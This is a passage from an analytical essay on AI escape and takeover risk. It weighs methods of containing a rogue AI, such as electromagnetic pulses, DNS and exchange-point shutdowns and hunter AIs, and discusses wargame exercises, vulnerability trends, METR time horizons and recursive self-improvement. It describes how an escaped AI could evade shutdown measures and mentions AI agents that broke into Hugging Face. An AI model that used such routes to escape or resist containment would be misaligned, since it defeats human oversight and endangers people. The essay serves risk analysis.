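A pulse works by creating sudden high voltages in wires. Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside about tenfold, and many data centres probably have good shielding. The pulse might therefore leave the AI's computers working while destroying the power grid that people need to fight the AI. The explosions would also look to other nuclear powers exactly like the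 start of a nuclear war.

The most practical way to shut down the internet might be through the domain name system, which translates names like example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the addresses expired. But people need names far more than machines do, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

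Attacking the system that directs traffic between networks would affect machines too, but the US government would need control over nearly all of the largest network operators, many of them abroad. Physically disconnecting everything would take too long to be useful, since there are more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic. All these methods would only contain the AI, and people would have to hunt down its copies without using the internet.

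Vermeer considers specialised AI more promising, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI would have one clear advantage, because people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from one defended device after another. This is a practical form of the strategy-stealing argument and has the same weakness, which is that people would have to trust the defending AI.

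Vermeer concludes that current technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, so prevention and advance planning are essential. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a last-minute shutdown. But he assumes the AI controls important physical systems and can survive without human maintainers, which no present system can do. He also leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. His paper therefore provides little evidence about an escape that people detect while the system is still on a few known machines.

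### Two exercises

In the Washington exercise that Krueger describes, the players were well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. They had the cooperation that Vermeer's scenarios lack, and got AI servers unplugged in every country. They still judged that they had lost, because they thought the AI still hiding on a few computers could probably outmanoeuvre everyone through hacking, manipulation or some method they had not thought of.

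The exercise is weak evidence that people would lose a real conflict. Its result depends on how clever the players imagined the AI to be, it was run only once, and the only description comes from someone who already thought extinction more likely than not. If most large servers really were off, an AI on a few machines would have little computing power and would have to start almost from nothing.

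When the players switched off every AI, they also removed the systems that might have opposed the rogue one. This lesson is more useful, and it does not depend on how clever the imagined AI is. A worldwide shutdown takes computing power away from the attacker but also from the defenders, so people would have to decide in advance which systems to trust and keep running.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise that RAND ran four times with different people, usually 10 to 16 at a time. Participants played senior US national security officials during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through digital infrastructure around the world. Many participants thought an effective response might be almost impossible because the agents had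 already spread so far. That spread was part of the scenario, so this finding too comes largely from the game's design.

Smith and colleagues use such games to find out what officials would need, not to estimate who would win. Participants preferred very different, sometimes incompatible, responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they wanted a fast way to identify the attacker. They also wanted secure backup communications and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. The need to identify the attacker is realistic, since in July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the break-in without knowing that its own agents had carried it out.

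### Attack and defence in software

Software security offers some data on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published software flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

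According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, about 1.4%, so twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited. By this estimate, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of the flaws from 2026, compared with about 700 of those from 2025. Other counts are lower because they use stricter definitions, but they also show an increase. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had added 324 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2026 as of 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

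The 1.4% figure also has a technical problem. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, deliberately does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. More organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number published without any change in how dangerous software is. A steady share of exploited flaws could therefore hide a change in the balance between attack and defence.

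So far, AI seems to have helped people find flaws more than exploit them. A VulnCheck researcher took this view in July, when attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws discovered by AI, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers attribute this year's rise in attacks mainly to the rapid exploitation of high-risk flaws, rather than to a large number of flaws unknown to the software's makers. Attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the fix repaired. Each published fix would then help them break into machines that have not yet installed it.

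Machines can go without fixes for years. Zero Day Clock shows that in the first week of September 2026, attackers were still trying flaws from 2017 and 2018 on decoy machines that researchers had set up to record attacks. Trying an old flaw takes almost no effort, so these attempts don't show how often such attacks work, but attackers would have little reason to continue if every machine had the fix.

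These figures are only a partial guide to what an escaped AI could do. People probably carried out most of the recorded attacks, and they have limited time and usually want money or information. An AI with more patience might use flaws that criminals ignore. The figures also cover only software, and the gap between attack and defence may be much wider in biology. But once everyone has fixed a flaw, no future attacker can use it, including an AI. If AI keeps finding flaws faster than programmers create them, and people install the fixes, software could eventually become much harder to attack. The weak point at present is installing the fixes, which depends on budgets and staff as much as on intelligence.

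### Building a world that can withstand hostile AI

The blogger José Luis Ricón draws a broader conclusion in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay written when GPT-3 was current. He takes the risk from AI seriously, but objects that people often assume, without examining how, that an advanced hostile AI would win. He argues that the odds "are not fixed" because they depend on the world around the AI. A small data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, however intelligent its software. An AI is dangerous today partly because it can rent computing power almost anonymously and because people are used to dealing with strangers through a screen. People can change some of these conditions, and Ricón thinks this might be easier than making every AI safe.

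Some people answer that a superintelligent AI would always find a way nobody had thought of, just as someone in the tenth century could not have imagined air conditioning. Ricón replies that air conditioning relies on physics unknown then, whereas people now roughly know the laws of physics. They can also predict the AI's general approach. It would need resources and protection, and would probably begin by hacking, bribing and impersonating people.

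This reply is only partly convincing. Finding 100,000 software flaws in 2026 required no new physics, yet the people who wrote and used the programs had presumably missed many of them. Defenders can know that an AI will try to hack its way in without knowing where. Ricón's argument is stronger for physical steps, such as obtaining dangerous biological material, because there are fewer routes and people can guard them.

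Gruetzemacher makes the same idea more specific, arguing that people would not need to outwit a superintelligent AI if they relied on physical and mathematical limits that it could not get around. Robots could have hardware that prevents them from operating without cryptographic authorisation, and power stations could have manual shutdown controls that only a person can operate. Reserves of food and medicine would help indirectly, because leaders would be more willing to shut down infrastructure in an emergency if they knew that people could live without it for a while. These measures might also deter an AI from attempting a takeover if it could tell that the attempt would probably fail.

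Such measures would work against many dangers at once. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that a world able to stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also be safe from a criminal, a hostile state or a single company using an obedient one. Even open-weight models would no longer threaten humanity's existence. Ricón likewise warns that aligned AI in a fragile world could give too much power to whoever controls it. Safety measures inside the AI lack this breadth, because they do nothing about models whose developers leave them out.

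Protecting against such a system would be difficult because defenders would have to secure power, water, hospitals, laboratories, banks and communications in many countries, while an attacker could look for the weakest. Some of the measures also conflict with commercial interests, since companies connect machines to the internet and automate them to save money. Ricón's case is therefore a better argument for lowering c than for believing that people could safely live with hostile superintelligence. Partial protection is still useful because it gives people more time to detect an escaped system and forces the system to take more steps that could expose it. But replacing equipment and training staff takes years, so much depends on how capable the attackers become in the meantime.

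## How fast AI capability is growing

Premise 5 is that AI capability is growing so fast that the other four premises will soon be true. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made an earlier and broader version of this argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He claimed that technology as a whole improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps people build the next. His best-known evidence was that the number of calculations per second that $1,000 could buy had grown exponentially for about a century. Whenever one kind of machine reached its limits, another took over, from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes to microchips. Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He thought this would surprise most people because they expect change to continue at the pace they have known, while exponential growth keeps accelerating. One metre doubled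 thirty times is about a million kilometres, compared with 30 metres for thirty one-metre steps.

Cheap computing alone does not make a machine intelligent, since a fast computer can run a useless program. So Kurzweil also predicted that people would find the right software once the hardware was powerful enough, partly by studying brain scans. Developers have since produced very capable software another way, by training neural networks on huge amounts of data. But the price of computing still doesn't measure how fast AI systems are gaining the abilities that matter for an escape.

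A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double, however large it already is. In symbols,

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d),

where h0 is the starting value, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time. Something that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year and about a thousandfold in five years.

It is less obvious what h should be. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, contrasts capability with temperature. One more degree Celsius is the same amount of warming whether the day is cold or hot, but one more point on an AI test can reflect a tiny improvement or an enormous one. Lewis argues that without a scale of equal steps, nobody can establish that AI capability itself is "improving exponentially" or levelling off. This is a good reason to distrust both claims, but we can still ask how fast a particular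 measurable quantity is growing, and hours of human work are at least a unit that everybody understands.

### METR's time horizon

The most cited measure is the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR, the organisation that later helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

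METR measures how long each task takes people by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and reviewers check for runs in which an agent cheated. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time the task took people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

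The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^β),

where T is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of four hours succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. In a long task, later steps depend on earlier ones, as when someone repairs a complicated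 program and each repair reveals another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

The human times come from people who have never seen the project before, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### From seven months to under four

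The first version of the chart, in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The long-run trend hardly changed, but the recent trend was clearly faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. The horizon was then doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a week of work, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

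| METR's estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | From 2019 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | From 2019 | 196 days |
| January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | Recent | About 3.6 months |

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. Growing from 16 hours to a full-time month of work, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings, which would take about two years at the slower pace and one year at the faster. Starting from a 40-hour week, it would take about 14 months at the slower pace and just over seven at the faster.

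Forecasters who follow this measure closely have found it hard to predict. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in March *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised the forecast to over 100 hours. METR's November update reports a horizon of one work week, which is near the top of the January range but well below the March figure, though the comparison is rough because the new tasks differ from the old ones. *METR Time Horizons*, another post from early 2026, predicted that the doubling time would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, but it had not done so by November 2026.

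The speed-up may not extend to all abilities. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found an acceleration on three measures, most of them concerned with programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models attempt without outside tools, but it had too little data to be sure. Programming and mathematics are also the subjects in which developers can most easily train models by reinforcement learning, where a model tries many solutions and the training reinforces those that a program marks as correct.

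Hacking is the ability most relevant to an escape. METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, which the UK AI Security Institute has measured separately. In December 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete without help was doubling roughly every eight months. That is much slower than METR's recent figures for its mixed set of tasks. But the institute's estimate is a year old and predates the models that attacked Hugging Face, so it is a poor guide to the present pace.

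### How accurate the curve is

METR's tasks have become too easy for the best models. When Cotra wrote in March 2026, the set had only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When a model fails so few tasks, chance results on a handful of them can greatly change its estimated horizon. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update therefore includes much longer tasks.

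Many of the human times are also guesses. In the January version, METR estimated the times for all but 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for the estimated times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were much less certain. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of about 2.3. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

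An error of this kind changes the predicted date at which AI will reach some level by only a little over four months at the present pace, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. A mistake about the doubling time is worse because its effect grows every year. ErnestScribbler points out that such a mistake could arise if the harder tasks went to stronger people, as they may have, though only METR could check this. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

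Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different distortion. METR's curve is based on the assumption that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using the results of 26 models, Fithian concludes that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. An increase in time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

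This could explain part of the apparent acceleration. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in February 2025, so models crossed the easy stretch in between. It can't explain all of it, because horizons kept doubling quickly after that stretch. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Both Claude horizons have wide error ranges, but this rate is close to METR's November figure.

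The choice of success rate also matters. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter, and considers its trend very similar to the 50% trend. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* were less sure, because Claude Opus 4.6, which had attracted attention for its 12-hour horizon at 50%, was roughly on the existing trend line at 80%. One reader suggested that measurement noise had inflated the 50% figure.

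The step from week-long to year-long tasks may be smaller for AI than the fifty-fold difference in hours suggests, because long projects can often be split into shorter tasks. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, since each step depends on the one before. But a team can split a month-long software project into parts, and a project of several years nearly always consists of shorter ones. If splitting worked perfectly, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the parts. Cotra doubts that it works perfectly, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. However, AI agents are cheap to run and don't tire, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do, which may make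 splitting easier.

### Tasks without a clear right answer

METR's original tasks all have results that a program can check. In ordinary work, people often disagree about whether a job is finished, and it can take months to find out whether a decision was good. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people for sharing the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. METR also rejects that reading. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that success rates fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. They found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons.

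The November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, but the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Because these results cover only one moment, they do not show whether the gap is closing.

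In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on the tasks that the company's researchers hand over to AI agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without help, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. Longer tasks needed more supervision. In OpenAI's data from January to July, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

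A success rate cannot keep doubling, because it stops at 100%, so the rise from 23% to 46% has to be converted into a change in time horizon before anyone can compare it with METR's trend. If METR's formula applies with β equal to 1, the horizon grew about 2.9-fold. Over the same eight months, a doubling time of seven months would give 2.2-fold growth and one of 3.6 months would give 4.7-fold, so OpenAI's figures would lie in between. But if β is only 0.5, meaning that success falls off more gradually as tasks get longer, the same two percentages imply eightfold growth, which is faster than either doubling time would give. The figures clearly show rapid improvement on real tasks, but they aren't enough to determine which doubling time is right.

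The figures also come from a company with an interest in how capable its products appear. Its researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and if they learned between March and November which ones suit an agent, the success rate would have risen even without better agents. If they delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, the true gain would be larger than the measured one.

### Naam's case that the charts are wrong

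In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses much the same data to argue that AI is far less capable than METR's chart suggests and is improving more slowly. He compares the horizons AI achieves on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's tasks. For models METR has not measured, he estimates horizons in hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests.

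At 80% success, the estimates for the same models are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times the horizon in Google's. For the best models as of 1 September 2026, the conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's real horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam also finds that the original forecast in *AI 2027*, the scenario behind the Washington exercise that Krueger describes, was more than 100 times too high for both companies.

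Naam argues that real horizons are shorter than METR's and grow more slowly. On its own, the first claim only delays the argument from one escape. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach METR's present level in about a year and a half. For the second claim, Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success grew far less than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continued, the gap would widen every month, which would seriously weaken premise 5. However, this finding is based on four months of data from one company at one success rate, and Naam himself asks for more data.

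One of the three objections Naam records is that the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure. This objection affects the size of the gap, because the 26.7-hour figure comes from a conversion and is well above the 16 hours at which METR considered its older measurements unreliable. It doesn't affect the short horizons in the companies' own data.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of other developers. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company has published less of it, and he criticises Anthropic for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on how much AI speeds up the company's research. This objection is important for premise 5 because, if only one system has to escape, the most capable developer matters more than the average one.

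The last objection is that some of the work researchers delegate may be impossible, or too poorly described for anyone to do as asked. If this were true of 15% of tasks at every length, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If it were true of more than 20%, no agent could reach 80%, so its horizon at that success rate would be zero however capable it became. METR can remove faulty tasks from its set, but a company's everyday work would still include them.

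This could help explain why the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents is so much shorter than their 50% horizon. The agents finish nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on such work is probably around two or three hours. By Naam's calculation, their 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes, which is more than ten times shorter. With β equal to 1, METR's formula would make it only four times shorter. Agents on real work therefore seem to fail quite often even when the task is short, perhaps because the instructions are unclear or the agents lack knowledge that everyone in the office has.

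The right success rate to use depends on the task. A manager who wants to leave agents unsupervised needs a rate of 80% or much higher, so Naam's figures are the better guide to whether AI can replace a researcher. An agent trying to break out of a network may be able to fail many times before it succeeds, so even the 50% horizon could understate what it can do, unless its failures alert somebody.

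### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI also went beyond tidy tests by giving six models tasks from its own staff's work and grading the results by hand, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to notice and correct their mistakes. The best result came from two Claude models, which did as well as a contractor on an analysis of a data centre.

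GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against Epoch's standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch index that Naam used. Models with similar scores on standard tests can therefore differ considerably at real work. This somewhat supports the objection that Anthropic is ahead, but it is a single test by one small organisation, and the 17-point gap cannot be converted into hours.

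The test also can't show how fast capability is growing, because Epoch has only one set of results. A system that fails to meet a demanding employer's standard could still be dangerous, since none of these tasks involved hacking or deceiving anyone. Breaking into a computer, like METR's tasks, has a clear sign of success, and an agent can practise it without human judges. Running a long deception or a secret laboratory is closer to the open-ended work at which models still fall short. The fast growth METR measured is therefore probably a better guide to how soon a system could escape than to how soon it could cause a catastrophe after escaping.

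## Whether the growth will continue or speed up

Past growth supports premise 5 only if it continues, and some researchers expect it to speed up because AI can do AI research. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic case in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes this line and disputes it.

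Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The improvements never stop, but together they come to little more than 20%.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap with a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Bostrom similarly argues in *Superintelligence* that once AI supplies most of the effort that goes into improving AI, any gain in ability adds proportionally to that effort. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) object to Chalmers's thesis, much as Lewis does about capability, that "proportionate" means nothing if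 people can only rank levels of intelligence. But they also think the thesis is less outlandish than it looks, because it has to hold only for enough steps to get far beyond human ability, and each step may be slow and indirect.

### A model of self-improvement

Economists avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by starting with something they can count. Cunningham and colleagues let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. The computing needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure A rose 700-fold. In a standard model of innovation,

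growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β),

where L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some tasks have to wait for others. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

If people do all the research, growth slows unless companies keep hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. L therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller. The table assumes that the first doubling of A takes six months.

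| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 2.9 years |
| 0 | The same | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 10 years |

With λ − β at 0.2, doubling times shorten so quickly that A would become infinite in just under four years. That is impossible, so the model must stop applying before then, but it doesn't show when. The last row matters as much for premise 5, because software that improves a thousandfold in ten years could still become dangerous, even though it is slowing down by this definition.

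The condition λ > β means that the ratio λ/β, called the return to research, exceeds 1. Researchers can estimate this ratio from history by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Their co-authors include Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

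The estimates are fragile because both growth rates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures for software progress including threefold a year for the main stage of training and tenfold a year for the whole process. Research effort could plausibly have tripled every year, given how fast companies have added staff and chips. If it did, threefold progress would put the return at exactly 1, and tenfold progress would put it at about 2.1. The available data are therefore compatible with both steady growth and an explosion.

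To sustain its own acceleration, AI progress needs both a good return and a large enough gain in research productivity from better AI, because people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents came out. In September 2026 they therefore concluded that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, although the gain per point had been rising.

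They also expect AI to help much more with some parts of the work than with others, which could produce growth spurts. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated all the computing in that stage, the total would only halve, so A would double once and then stop growing. A few months of very fast progress could therefore mean either that an explosion is starting or that AI is quickly using up the improvements that are easy for it to make.

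### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data, and conducted about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

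The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations for the 1.4 figure being lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

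METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR found no bottleneck holding back further progress. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

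Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment, but one member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during this period. The member declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

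METR thought that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, whereas a company preparing to sell shares to the public might want to exaggerate it. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

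The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also explains that outsiders who looked only at released models could miss the acceleration, because they could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

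The public evidence clearly favours some acceleration. METR's best estimate is a full doubling, which deserves weight because METR saw more than it could publish, but the low end of its published range is hardly any acceleration. A doubled pace also may not keep rising. If Anthropic's progress stays at twice the old rate, each year will bring as much progress as two years did before. Only a further rise in the pace would suggest that λ exceeds β.

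### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she draws on it to argue that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up human researchers about tenfold.

1. AI ability depends on software and training compute multiplied together. Training compute has not grown faster than before, so software has to account for the entire speed-up. If software used to provide half of all progress, it must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If it used to provide two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
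2. Better software takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so that the pace of software progress follows the square root of labour when the computing stays on its old trend. Doubling the pace then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The help from AI must therefore keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and after several months Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at about ten.

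Cotra illustrates the tenfold figure with a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Having nine assistants would help each researcher less, because ten people get in each other's way.

Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the answer. If software used to provide half of all progress, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up implies a labour speed-up of about 2.6 to 25, even before the third step. The square root comes from assuming that labour counts for half of software progress. If it counted for two thirds, the second step would give a speed-up of about three to five, and if it counted for only a third, eight to 27.

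Cotra's second step also requires the computing used for both training and experiments to have stayed on its old trend. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, but did not publicly establish the same for experiments. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, they would need less help from AI to reach the same pace.

Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. But people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and agreement between two such uncertain numbers is weak evidence. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's statement that its agents do three days of work for each day its human researchers do. If those days were equally valuable, total research labour would be four times what people provide alone,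 a large increase but well short of tenfold.

The direction of Cotra's argument is better supported than the specific number. As long as progress depends on computing as well as on researchers, AI has to speed up the researchers by more than it speeds up progress. A doubling in the pace of progress would therefore mean that AI was more than a modest help to researchers. But very large gains in research speed would also produce much smaller gains in AI ability, which counts against the simplest versions of Good's intelligence explosion.

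### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes the most general objection, that exponential growth in a finite system cannot go on forever. It criticises a popular illustration in which someone pours water into the bed of Lake Michigan, doubling the amount every 18 months. After 60 years almost no water is visible, after 80 years it is 40 feet deep, and after 85 years the lake is full.

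The objection that exponential growth must eventually end is correct, and for computing power the limit may be fairly close. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by about 150,000, which no foreseeable supply of electricity or money could support. But knowing that a limit exists is not enough to know where it is, and AI might become able to cause a catastrophe well before its growth levels off.

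Brookings also argued in July 2025 that the slowdown had already begun. It pointed to the disappointing GPT-4.5 and found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research at the level of an ordinary human technician. But METR's time horizon has since grown faster than before, and agents now do a substantial share of the research at the leading companies.

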